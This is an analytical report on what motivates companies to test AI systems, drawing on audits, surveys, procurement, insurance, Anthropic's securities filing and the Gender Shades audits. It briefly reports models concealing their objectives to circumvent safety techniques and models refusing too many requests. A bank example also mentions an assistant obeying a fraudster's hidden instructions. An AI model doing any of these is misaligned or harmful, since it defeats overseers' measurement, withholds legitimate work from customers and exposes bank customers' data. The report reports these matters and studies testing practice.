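The audits also concentrated on bias, privacy and explainability (whether people can understand why a system reached a decision). Schiff and colleagues attribute this to regulators' emphasis on technical risks, and say that regulation often shaped what clients wanted validated. The public's priorities are somewhat different. The 161 empirical studies from 2019 to August 2025 that Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* include one by Jakesch and colleagues (2022), who found that the general public tended to prioritise safety and privacy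 over other values. A company that chose its tests to reassure the public would cover privacy, as these audits did, but would probably also give safety more prominence.

The developers of leading AI models publish more than the typical audit client, but their results are hard to compare. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) looked for published scores for seven prominent models on a set of safety and responsible AI benchmarks. Most were missing, and only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two benchmarks. According to the report, developers run internal tests but rarely disclose the results in a form that outsiders can compare. By contrast, nearly all report scores on standard capability tests.

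### Other companies' failures

All 16 practitioners interviewed by Wang and colleagues named the fear of bad press as a major reason for companies to give responsible AI more priority. Six said it was useful to have a ready list of other companies' public failures, and one called pointing to such failures "the most effective thing". Several used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. One practitioner at a large financial company said these cautionary tales help win support because they show that things can go wrong even when a company thinks it is in control.

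In the earlier condition for when testing is worthwhile, a list of failures raises an executive's estimate of *p*, the chance that a fault becomes public, even if the company's own customers haven't complained. One firm's scandal may therefore lead many others to test, and a researcher who looked only at the firm in the news would miss those tests.

In the older studies reviewed by Deng and colleagues, too, developers often tested for unfair bias only after a public incident or because one employee insisted. Some organisations told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of actively looking for harmful biases. Studies published since 2023 more often describe established in-house procedures, so testing at these companies may now depend less on public incidents.

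Companies can fear bad press for reasons other than losing customers. One of Wang's interviewees said that press attention makes lawsuits more likely, and that even a weak case could force a company to hand over embarrassing documents. A company with that worry might test just as much even if its customers never saw the coverage. The interviews do not show how much of the fear is about trust and how much is about legal costs.

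### Why some companies keep quiet

The same fear can stop a company from talking about its work. A participant at a social media company told Wang and colleagues that the company was working on responsible AI but was too scared to discuss this publicly, or to introduce anything that would make the work visible, in case a journalist called its efforts inadequate.

A company that announces its tests invites people to ask why it did not run more, and praise does little to offset that risk. Good press was generally a weak motivator in the interviews. The only notable exception was one participant's organisation, which received a public ethics award and then wanted to live up to it.

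One participant gave other reasons for companies' caution about speaking publicly, mentioning uncertainty about whether responsible AI work might itself create legal risk and saying that executives may not want to set a precedent that others will hold them to later. Public statements are therefore a poor guide to which companies test. Some may test a good deal but say little about it, which suggests that they are not testing to impress the public.

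### A competitive edge that few customers request

British companies gave the government a more optimistic account. CDEI, a government advisory body, held ministerial roundtables, a symposium and interviews for its *Industry temperature check* (2022), and ran an online survey with 41 respondents. Participants strongly believed that assurance could give a company "a competitive edge" by building customers' trust and preventing the kind of failure that destroys it. They also named compliance with existing and future regulation as a key driver.

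Yet lack of demand ranked as a high-priority barrier to assurance in two of the three sectors surveyed, recruitment and self-driving vehicles, and as a medium-priority one in finance. If few customers ask for assurance, the advantage it offers is at best potential. Recruitment firms often buy their AI tools and may assume that the supplier has already made the necessary checks. In the vehicle sector, respondents wanted certificates or similar marks because, like careful sellers in Akerlof's market, they had few ways to show customers what they had done.

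The participants also had reasons to speak well of assurance. One of the two roundtables was for companies that sell it, and CDEI's programme aimed to help that industry grow. Their belief that assurance gives companies a competitive edge is good evidence of how sellers present it, but weaker evidence of why customers buy it.

Demand does seem to matter once a company can see it. Deng and colleagues cite studies by Gutierrez Lopez and Halford (2025) and Schor and colleagues (2024) in which work on explainability gained support inside companies after customers showed they wanted it. A participant in the study by Wang and colleagues, from a small company that makes hiring software, gave one of the clearest statements of trust as a motive in the interviews, saying the company would have no customers unless it earned the trust of underserved communities and of small firms that cannot afford biased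 systems.

Competition can also be a motive. Seven of Wang's participants said that publicity about companies that had mistreated or dismissed their responsible AI teams gave other companies a reason to set themselves apart. One added that a smaller company could compete with richer rivals more easily on responsibility than on generative AI. But another participant said that companies don't have to do much to demonstrate responsibility, because no one agrees on how much is enough.

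### When the business case produces only a surface

Practitioners talk about trust and competition partly because they need to persuade their employers. In more than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, responsible AI often had a lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners suggested four main ways to win more support:

- make the work easier to do;
- point to long-term profit and reputation;
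- show that customers or users want it;
- invoke current or future regulation.

Practitioners in many of the studies worried that arguments from profit were more likely to produce surface compliance than real change. If an executive approves a test to protect the brand, the test only has to be thorough enough to do that, and nobody has a reason to fix faults that outsiders will never notice. The review cites Metcalf and colleagues (2019) and Mittal and colleagues (2024), who describe companies that adopted fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations and did little about the underlying harms. Critics use the term "safety-washing" for presenting something as safety work mainly to look responsible.

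A company that sincerely wants a good test may still give its testers too little time to do one. Practitioners told Lancaster and colleagues (2024) and Smith and colleagues (2025) that unreasonable deadlines limited them to surface-level checks for bias, and that they could have done deeper analyses with more time.

It is also doubtful that legal motives lead to better tests than reputational ones. In finance, recruitment and healthcare, where privacy and anti-discrimination laws already apply, Deng and colleagues found that organisations often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned people with the expertise to do it. They compare this with American employers' response to anti-discrimination law, which was to set up procedures that courts accepted as evidence of good faith, even where practices had not changed.

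Testing motivated by reputation can still be thorough. IBM's *The AI ethics trust engine*, published in October 2025, describes a global financial services firm where a senior leader called reputational risk "a key factor in justifying positive returns". His team reviewed the fairness of loan pricing that relied on a credit-scoring algorithm. They checked whether each of the model's 165 inputs had a plausible causal link to a person's ability to repay, and removed three that did not. This is a single case, and IBM sells AI governance products.

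### What executives tell consultancies

Surveys reach many more companies than interviews do, but recent ones mostly ask what companies gained from responsible AI, not why they started. IBM and Oxford Economics, a research firm, surveyed 915 executives in 19 countries about the benefits their organisations had realised from investing in AI ethics. Increased trust was named by 61%, a stronger reputation by 57% and lower reputational risk by 54%. McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* reports lower figures from an earlier survey. Among companies that had invested in responsible AI, 34% reported more consumer trust and 29% a better brand reputation, while 42% reported greater efficiency and lower costs. In a survey by PwC (2025), 55% of business leaders said responsible AI improved customer experience and innovation.

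IBM, McKinsey and PwC all have a commercial interest in these answers. IBM sells software and consulting for AI governance, and its report begins with a page on how it can help clients. McKinsey and PwC advise companies on the same subject. The figures may still be accurate, but a benefit that an executive reports afterwards may not be why the company decided to test. For example, a company could test because its lawyers insisted and later find that customers were pleased.

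IBM's survey comes closest to asking about motives. Its analysts scored each organisation on four business justifications for AI ethics (compliance, brand reputation, trust and growth) and used a statistical method to group organisations with similar scores. The largest group focused on brand. The next emphasised trust among staff, so that they would use AI, and another pursued revenue. A smaller group valued all four justifications, including compliance.

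This may not contradict the auditors, who put regulation first, because the analysts standardised the scores before grouping, measuring each organisation against the sample average. Suppose nearly every company rates compliance at nine out of ten, while ratings for brand range from four to eight. A company that gives brand an eight would be well above average on brand and could end up in that group, even though it cares more about compliance. According to IBM's heading, "most" organisations view AI ethics as a market differentiator, but the largest of four groups need not be a majority, and the report does not give the groups' sizes.

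McKinsey surveyed about 500 organisations in December 2025 and January 2026. Its *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) suggests that their motives are shifting from compliance towards value and performance. Its evidence is that respondents reported improvements, including in customer trust, more often than negative outcomes, and that some regulations seemed to have less influence than before, but neither finding shows why a company invested.

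Another explanation for the finding about regulation is that companies may be paying attention to different rules. Stanford HAI, which ran the survey jointly with McKinsey, reports that the share of organisations citing the GDPR as an influence fell from 65% in 2024 to 60% in 2025. The GDPR remained the most cited regulation, but Stanford HAI describes a shift towards rules and technical standards written specifically for AI. In *Can AI governance catch up to innovation*, the IAPP, a professional association for people who work in privacy and AI governance, concludes from the index that investment in governance is becoming a practical requirement for entering a market.

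### The motive and the sales pitch

An outside auditor learns a client's motives mainly from the client, and often from its data scientists or compliance staff rather than the person who approved the budget. Outside auditors also meet only companies that wanted an audit, so they can say little about why others did not want one. Because new regulation brings them business, the external auditors in the study by Schiff and colleagues may have overstated its role, although the internal auditors had less reason to.

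Employees know more about their company's decisions than outsiders do, but only four of the 16 people who spoke to Wang and colleagues were managers or executives. Ten were scientists or engineers. The researchers recruited partly through their own networks and asked what had worked in the past, so companies where nothing had worked probably received less attention. Two of the three authors work for a company in the responsible AI business.

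A harder problem is that practitioners choose their arguments to suit the listener. When a team wanted as much data as possible, one of Wang's participants told them that a more transparent system would encourage people to talk more, and so produce more data. Another had a standard set of arguments but used different ones for risk managers and data scientists. A third said some colleagues would support fairness work if they saw it as a matter of AI safety and long-term benefit, but not if they saw it as compliance.

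Suppose an engineer wants to test a lending model because she thinks it treats some applicants unfairly. She shows the finance director a newspaper story about a rival's biased model, and he approves the test to protect the company's reputation. If he would have refused without the story, concern about public trust led the company to test, even though the engineer was not thinking about it. But if she also had a memo about a forthcoming law that would have persuaded him just as well, the company would have tested anyway. In both cases, an interviewer who asked either of them about the decision would probably hear about the newspaper story.

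A record of which proposals executives approved or refused, and the arguments staff made for each, would help to tell these cases apart, but research of that kind is rare. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, while only three observed practitioners at work and two ran controlled experiments. Most concerned older kinds of AI, such as predictive systems, rather than generative AI. The reviewers call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where the pace and stakes may produce different pressures. These companies' safety tests are among the most prominent in the world, but there is little independent interview evidence about why they run them.

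## Demands from business customers, investors and insurers

Customers, investors and insurers can demand evidence before they commit money, so commercial deals provide a firmer record of motives than interviews, which depend on what people remember and are willing to say. These demands are often made in private. A supplier may win a contract with a good test report that the public never hears about, so a company can test to win stakeholders' confidence while caring little about public trust.

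### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a bank wants an AI assistant to answer customers' questions about their accounts. A software vendor has built one on a leading developer's model, so the bank depends on both companies but signs a contract only with the vendor.

The bank's risk staff first list what could go wrong. The assistant might quote the wrong overdraft fee, show one customer another's balance, or obey instructions that a fraudster has hidden in a message. The bank needs test results that cover these failures, so a high score for refusing to discuss weapons would be almost useless to it.

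The bank then sends the vendor a questionnaire about its security, its certificates, the model it uses and its tests for each harm on the list. The answer "We red-team our product regularly" doesn't help the bank, because a vendor that spends one afternoon a year on it could say the same. A useful answer includes the model version, the safeguards in place, the source and number of test cases, the pass mark, who ran the test, and the failures.

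The bank needs about 3,000 test conversations without a leak to be 95% confident that the assistant leaks a balance in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. If a vendor has run only 200 conversations without a leak, the bank can say with the same confidence only that the rate is below about 1.5%.

Next, the bank tests the assistant on its customers' past questions, with the names removed. The vendor could not have run this test because it has neither the questions nor the bank's fee tables.

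The contract makes the vendor's answers binding. The vendor might guarantee that its test report is accurate, agree to report incidents within three days, and let the bank's auditors inspect its records. The bank will also want compensation for a leak, which the vendor will want to cap. If the cap is one year's fees of £500,000 and a serious leak would cost the bank £5 million, the vendor would pay at most a tenth of the loss, so it has less reason than the bank to want the tests done.

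Once the developer updates its model, the test report describes a product that the bank no longer uses. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors of leading developers state the conditions under which their findings hold, and that the findings lapse automatically when those conditions change. A similar rule would suit the bank's contract, which could require new tests after every change of model.

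### Certifying the organisation, not the model

Papakonstantinou and colleagues describe AI risk assessments in business and public procurement as cumbersome and unstandardised. If 50 banks each write their own questionnaire, an AI vendor selling to all of them has to answer 50. With a certificate, the vendor could go through one audit and show the result to every customer.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard from 2023 for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and routines with which an organisation governs its AI. To be certified, a company must, among other things, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, keep records, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside auditor reads documents, interviews staff and samples records to see whether the company does this. The auditor may well check that the company tests its models, but the standard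 sets no maximum rate of harmful answers, and the auditor does not have to query a model.

A vendor that tolerates a leaked balance in one conversation in 10,000 and a vendor that tolerates one in 100 could in principle both hold the certificate, if both justify their limits, run their tests and keep good records. The bank would learn from the certificate that someone at each vendor is responsible for testing and that the tests will probably continue after the next release, which it could not learn from a single test report. It would still need the test results to learn which assistant leaks less.

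Papakonstantinou and colleagues compare ten schemes and rate ISO/IEC 42001 as strong on assurance and on coverage of a system's whole life, but as providing no market signal. The last rating seems a little harsh. SOC 2, a data-protection standard, also concerns a company's controls, and large customers made it nearly compulsory. Its success suggests that buyers can make this kind of certificate matter if they insist on it.

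### What customers want besides safety

Business customers also make demands that conflict with safety work. Many want "zero data retention", meaning that the developer keeps none of the material their staff enter. This makes it harder for the developer to notice a criminal using a customer's stolen login to plan a cyberattack. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) presents a compromise, worked out with more than 100 customers in finance, healthcare, law and other sectors. Data for detecting misuse would be kept in cloud storage that the customer controls. Until the system was ready, Anthropic promised eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, powerful models whose potential for misuse had prompted the work.

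Anthropic had at first required customers to let it store their data, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI had recently previewed a very similar system, so both companies seem to have felt the same pressure. Axios also reported that Anthropic was trying to relax some safeguards on its newest models because customers were concerned that the models were too cautious and refused requests too often. Relaxing them would not necessarily make the models less safe, since some refusals may have blocked harmless work.

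Price matters to customers as well. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, head of the company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating". Papakonstantinou and colleagues concede that price, convenience, speed and brand still drive many purchases. They conclude that a certificate will change little unless procurement rules, investors' checks or insurance prices take it into account.

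Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% over the third quarter of 2026, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz considered disappointing for the company. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) mentions problems over data retention, unpopular models, an impressive rival from OpenAI and a possible seasonal dip, but not customers who doubted Anthropic's safety tests.

### Reputation in Anthropic's securities filing

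In October 2026 Anthropic filed the documents for a stock market listing. An American company that sells shares to the public must describe the main risks to its business, and investors can sue if it misleads them. This liability makes a filing more reliable than an advertisement, but it also encourages lawyers to list every risk they can think of. Anthropic's description of its risks takes up about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

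Anthropic warns that if its technology caused harm, it could lose customers, damage its reputation, and face lawsuits or action by regulators, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026). Its revenue was $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.163 billion a year earlier, and PitchBook (2026) put the share from businesses at 80%. On these figures, losing 1% of business revenue would have cost Anthropic about $130 million over the half-year.

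A reputation for safety can also lose a company business. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that its position on AI safety could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". The company had already refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a national security risk. Nolan reports Anthropic's warning that customers might respond to the dispute by delaying or cancelling purchases, or by demanding extra protection in their contracts. The refusal could therefore make business customers more nervous, even if it reassures some members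 of the public.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is good evidence that the company expects a loss of confidence to hurt its sales, but it does not establish that Anthropic would test less if its sales were not at risk. On the cover, the company describes itself as a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Someone who believes in that purpose would want tests even if no customer asked for them.

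The intended audience may also have shaped the filing. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic wanted to sound like as normal a company as possible and played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, the filing makes Anthropic's motives look more commercial than they are. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the company wrote at length about dangers to shareholders but said little about dangers to everyone else. The imbalance is unsurprising in a document meant for shareholders, but it means that investors can get the information they need without the public getting what it needs.

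Nolan reports that Anthropic warned prospective investors that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline". The company attributed this to the models having become better at circumventing some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives.

### What investors ask about

Investors have financial reasons to care about testing. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes explains that an AI failure could cost investors money through legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployment or damage to business customers' trust.

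It is less clear that investors examine safety tests. PitchBook's June 2026 scorecard for Anthropic gives a 25% weight to revenue quality, 20% each to capital efficiency, governance and the durability of the company's competitive advantage, and 15% to its independence in computing power. Safety testing has no weight of its own. A serious failure could lower the revenue score, but only after customers react.

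The best-known figures on investors' attitudes come from the survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners that Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite. Nixon and Vromen first published the results in *Responsible AI: The VC Perspective*, a March 2026 report from Reframe Venture, which ran the survey with two partner organisations. In the survey, 73% of respondents linked stronger responsible-AI practices to financial success, and 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. If everyone answered every question, those percentages represent about 41 people and eight people.

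Reframe Venture recruited at least some respondents through an open invitation in its newsletter, hoping to go from 50 responses to 100. People who answer such an invitation are probably more interested in responsible AI than most investors, so 73% may well be too high for investors as a whole. The 14% is harder to dismiss, because if even interested investors doubt their ability to assess AI risks, the rest are unlikely to be much better at it. Nixon, quoted in Project Liberty's *Pioneering VC Survey*, says the sample includes investors from some of the largest firms, but these too may have been the more interested ones.

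The organisers concluded in ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business* that venture capitalists believe responsible AI matters financially but struggle to use it in their decisions. Questionnaires now exist to help them, such as the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Responsible AI Assessment & Benchmark for Venture Capital and AI Companies*, which gives a company recommendations suited to its stage of growth. The company decides whether to share its answers, so an investor still has to ask for them and then check whether they are true.

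### Share prices after AI incidents

Share prices show how investors respond to an event, and researchers usually measure that response with an event study. *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen, 2026) explains the method in the context of lawsuits. Researchers estimate how a share normally moves with its industry and the wider market, then use that relationship to predict its return on the day of the event. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the predicted return, and the cumulative abnormal return is the sum of abnormal returns over several days.

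In February 2023, shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by more than 7% in a day, cutting its market value by about $100 billion, after reporters noticed a factual error about a telescope in an advertisement for its chatbot Bard. If market and industry movements implied a fall of 1.5% that day, the abnormal return (the part those movements do not explain) was about −6%. This figure still does not isolate the effect of the error, because Microsoft had presented its AI search engine the day before and investors may have decided that Google was falling behind. The error was also at most a minor safety failure.

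There is little systematic research on AI incidents. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) examines five American firms and reports an average short-term cumulative abnormal return of −21.04%. The financial industry as a whole lost 0.13% over three days. The firms with incidents also had a higher risk of bankruptcy and lower operating cash flow than firms without them.

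A loss of a fifth of a company's value would be a strong reason to test, but one firm can distort an average over only five. Four falls of 5% and one of 85% would also average about a fifth. The comparison with other firms is also inconclusive, because companies already in financial trouble may be more likely to neglect their systems. Even for cyberattacks, which have a much longer record, average share-price losses that look highly significant with standard methods can become statistically insignificant once researchers correct for known biases.

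The effect of an AI incident on a developer's share price is also hard to measure because bad news about one company can move its whole industry. Suppose an incident cuts a developer's share price by 10%, and its rivals' by 4% because investors expect new regulation for all of them. If the developer's shares normally move one-for-one with its rivals', a researcher using the rivals as a benchmark would predict a 4% fall and attribute only the remaining 6% to the incident. If the rivals' shares instead rose 2% because customers switched to them, the same method would attribute a 12% fall to the incident.

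To learn whether investors reward testing, researchers would need to study good news too, such as a new certificate or a clean audit. They could not have done so for Anthropic before its listing, because its shares were not publicly traded and so had no daily price.

### What insurance can reward

Insurance could make testing worthwhile where customers and courts do not. A developer with £10 million in assets might have a 1% chance each year of causing £200 million of damage. The expected damage is £2 million a year, but the developer cannot lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is £100,000. Testing that costs £300,000 and halves the risk would prevent £1 million of expected damage but save the developer only £50,000, so the developer would not test.

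Now suppose the law requires the developer to insure against the full £200 million. If premiums equal expected losses, testing reduces its premium from £2 million to £1 million, so it tests. The insurer is the stakeholder whose confidence matters, although the developer seeks that confidence only because the law requires the insurance.

This works only if the insurer can recognise good testing. If it cannot, and charges everyone £1.5 million, a developer gets no discount for testing. Insurance can even weaken safety, because a company that no longer bears its own losses has less reason to prevent them. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard. Insurers can set premiums individually, leave part of each loss with the customer, monitor its conduct, or refuse to cover companies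 that lack certain safeguards. In other industries, some insurers have enforced safety codes and paid for research. Others have charged too little in order to win market share, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information.

Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that harm people other than the customer, since market pressure is weakest there. But insurers know least about these losses. Suppose an insurer has covered 20 developers for five years without a catastrophe. The chance of this would be 37% if each developer's risk were 1% a year, and 13% if it were 2%. The insurer therefore has only weak grounds for choosing between the two rates, though the higher one implies twice the premium. The developers would also be selling very different models by the end of the five years.

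The largest losses may be uninsurable. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity for a catastrophic AI incident. Trout would require developers to insure against catastrophic risks in particular, ideally through a specialised mutual (an insurer owned by its policyholders). He doubts that such an arrangement would emerge without government intervention. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the subject but did not fund his research.

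### Who pays the auditor

An insurer that can't judge a developer's tests could rely on an auditor who can. This is one purpose of the frontier AI auditing that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026. They define "frontier" systems as general-purpose ones no more than a year behind the most advanced. Auditors would see confidential material, including model internals and records of decisions, and check the developer's claims and practices. The audit would cover the whole company, because a model can do harm inside it before any customer uses it. An auditor could also vouch for evidence too sensitive to publish, which would help a careful developer overcome the problem in Akerlof's market for lemons, where buyers can't tell good products from bad.

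The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the starting point for frontier AI generally. At the second, which they want the most advanced developers to reach soon, auditors get more confidential information and rely less on the company's own statements. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, and only the fourth would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. For now, customers and insurers therefore have to accept some claims on trust, even from a well-audited developer.

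Brundage and colleagues want governments to create demand for audits by requiring them when buying AI, especially for health and defence, and by making frontier developers hold explicit insurance for AI risks. They also want regulators to decide quickly whether insurers may exclude such risks. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems and might gain business from these measures, though not every contributor endorses every claim.

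The developer would normally pay for its own audit. An auditor with five clients of equal size could lose a fifth of its income by writing a harsh report. Developers can already influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information. Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose their financial ties, standardise contracts so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and impose a waiting period on people who move between auditing and the industry. A separate body, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. For example, an insurer could commission the audit, and it would have a reason to want problems found because it would share the losses. But an insurer competing for customers may also prefer an audit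 that does not drive them away.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues report that Connecticut's governor signed a law in June 2026 creating a pilot programme in which independent organisations assess whether AI systems meet safety objectives that the state defines. Because the state defines the objectives, a developer could not look for an auditor with easier ones. If it can choose among the organisations, however, it might still look for the one with the easiest tests.

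## Published audits and rankings that name companies

Researchers rarely learn what happens when a bank questions a vendor in private, but when an outsider publishes test results about named companies, they know the companies and the date, and can often test the products again later. This allows a natural experiment, in which researchers compare the named companies with similar ones that were not named.

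### The Gender Shades audit

The best-known case is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial systems that guess from a photograph whether a face is a man's or a woman's. The systems were Microsoft's, IBM's and Face++, made by the Chinese company Megvii. Buolamwini and Gebru chose Microsoft and IBM for their market share and large investments in AI, and Face++ because earlier studies had found that face recognition systems tend to work better on faces from the part of the world where their makers are based. Google was not included because it offered no public gender classifier at the time.

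Existing collections of test photographs contained few dark-skinned women, who made up only 4.4% of the people in one collection. The researchers therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale, which the researchers split into lighter and darker halves.

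*Gender Shades* reports that the three products were right about 88% to 94% of the time overall, but their error rates for darker-skinned women were 20.8% for Microsoft, 34.5% for Face++ and 34.7% for IBM. Random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. Error rates were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, 0.7% to 12.0% for darker-skinned men and 1.7% to 7.1% for lighter-skinned women.

In the South African portraits, which were of comparable quality and included people of many skin types, Microsoft's software misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women but no men or lighter-skinned women. Poor photographs could have explained part of the difference in the full set, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones.

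The researchers sent the paper, with the company names removed, to the three companies on 19 December 2017. On 9 February 2018 the *New York Times* reported the findings and linked to a version that named all three. Computer security researchers similarly warn the maker of a faulty product before they tell the public.

### The same test fifteen months later

Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same portraits in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and the much smaller Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

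| Company | Darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, May 2017 | Lighter-skinned men, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (named) | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Face++ (named) | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| IBM (named) | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Kairos (not named) | no test | 22.5% | no test | 0.0% |
| Amazon (not named) | no test | 31.4% | no test | 0.0% |

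All three named companies had released new versions. IBM took 66 days, Microsoft 189 and Face++ 190. Their overall error rates also fell, by between 5.7 and 8.3 percentage points, so they did not have to give up overall accuracy to treat the groups more equally.

If the 66 days began with the December warning, IBM's new version came out about two weeks after the newspaper article. IBM had probably started work on it before the public knew anything, but had reason to expect that the public would find out soon.

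### Why the comparison is not proof

There is good evidence that the audit influenced IBM and Microsoft, since both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates. General progress in the field is a weak alternative explanation, because Amazon had comparable resources and still misclassified nearly a third of darker-skinned women.

To estimate the effect of publicity, researchers would need to subtract the unnamed companies' improvement from the named companies' improvement. They can't do this because nobody tested the unnamed companies, Amazon and Kairos, in 2017. Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women fell by 19 points. If Amazon's had been 50% in 2017, it would have fallen by almost as much without anyone naming the company.

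Five companies is also a very small sample. Three companies can be picked from five in ten ways, so even if naming had no effect and the companies were otherwise alike, the three named ones would have had the lowest error rates one time in ten. The companies were not alike, either. Raji and Buolamwini chose Amazon after it emerged that the company was promoting its software to police forces, and Kairos because it had already engaged publicly with the first audit, which means the publicity had reached it too.

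Even if the audit caused the improvement, the companies may not have acted out of fear of losing trust. Engineers who had never compared error rates by skin type might have learned of the problem from the audit and promptly fixed it. Rivalry is another possible motive, because each company could see that the others had received the same criticism. A cleaner experiment would send private reports to some companies, chosen at random, and publish the results of the others.

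IBM's account of its progress shows how much an audit's result depends on who scores it. The company replicated the audit and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM counted only answers to which its software assigned a confidence above 99%, whereas the auditors counted every answer, as a customer would if they used the labels without checking the confidence scores.

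### What the companies fixed, and what they left

By October 2019 Amazon had also undergone a public audit and released a new version of its software. In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on photographs of 80 celebrities. No earlier audit had covered Clarifai. For each task they compared the best and worst results among the same four groups.

The gap on gender was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft and 0.50 for Amazon, but 19.10 for Clarifai. The gap on age, which no public audit had examined, was about 29 points for both Microsoft and Amazon. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may lead companies to fix only the tasks that auditors test in public.

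The pattern fits that explanation, though age is also harder to guess. Microsoft's software guessed age to within eight years only 74% of the time, and Amazon's only 58%. There were also no earlier figures for age, so the companies may have reduced that gap too. Clarifai's gap on age was only 11 points, but its software was right just 55% of the time overall, so it had less room to do worse for any one group.

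A separate US government evaluation in 2019 tested 189 face recognition algorithms on another task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African-American faces than for white ones. The industry's progress on guessing gender had evidently not fixed the problem in its other products.

The companies also changed their policies and product offerings. In spring 2018 Microsoft set up an AI ethics committee and IBM published its "Principles for Trust and Transparency". In June 2020, during nationwide protests over racial injustice in the United States, IBM left the facial recognition market, Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until Congress passed a law. Two years later Microsoft announced that it would withdraw the features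 that guess a person's gender and age. Raji and colleagues had warned that classifying people by gender can harm transgender people, among others, even when the software is accurate. They also warned that auditors who push for better scores on this task may help to normalise it.

*Gender Shades* is famous partly because companies responded to it, so it is a poor guide to what a typical audit achieves. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and also examined audits by journalists, regulators, law firms and others. They concluded that it is fairly uncommon for an audit to lead to consequences such as a product change, a recall or a new rule.

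### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The audits of face analysis measured how products behaved. Another way to name companies is to rank them by what they publish. Since 2023, researchers from Stanford and other universities have done this for developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which many other products run. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index has 100 indicators, and a company earns a point for each one on which it discloses enough. The results so far come from Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*:

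| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Who gathered the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The researchers |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six |

The gain in 2024 was partly real, because companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Some revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used to train their models. Other points were easy to earn, such as those for stating that no human workers had helped to create the training data. The change of method also raised scores, because a company that writes its own report can provide answers that a researcher would not find.

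The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, while 55 were new and the rest were revised. Some standards became stricter. A company could previously earn a point for describing its model's capabilities as vaguely as "text generation", but it now had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for. Seven of the 23 companies that the researchers approached agreed to write a report, half as many as the year before. Those seven averaged 54 points and the other six scored companies averaged 25, although companies that agree to take part may be more open anyway.

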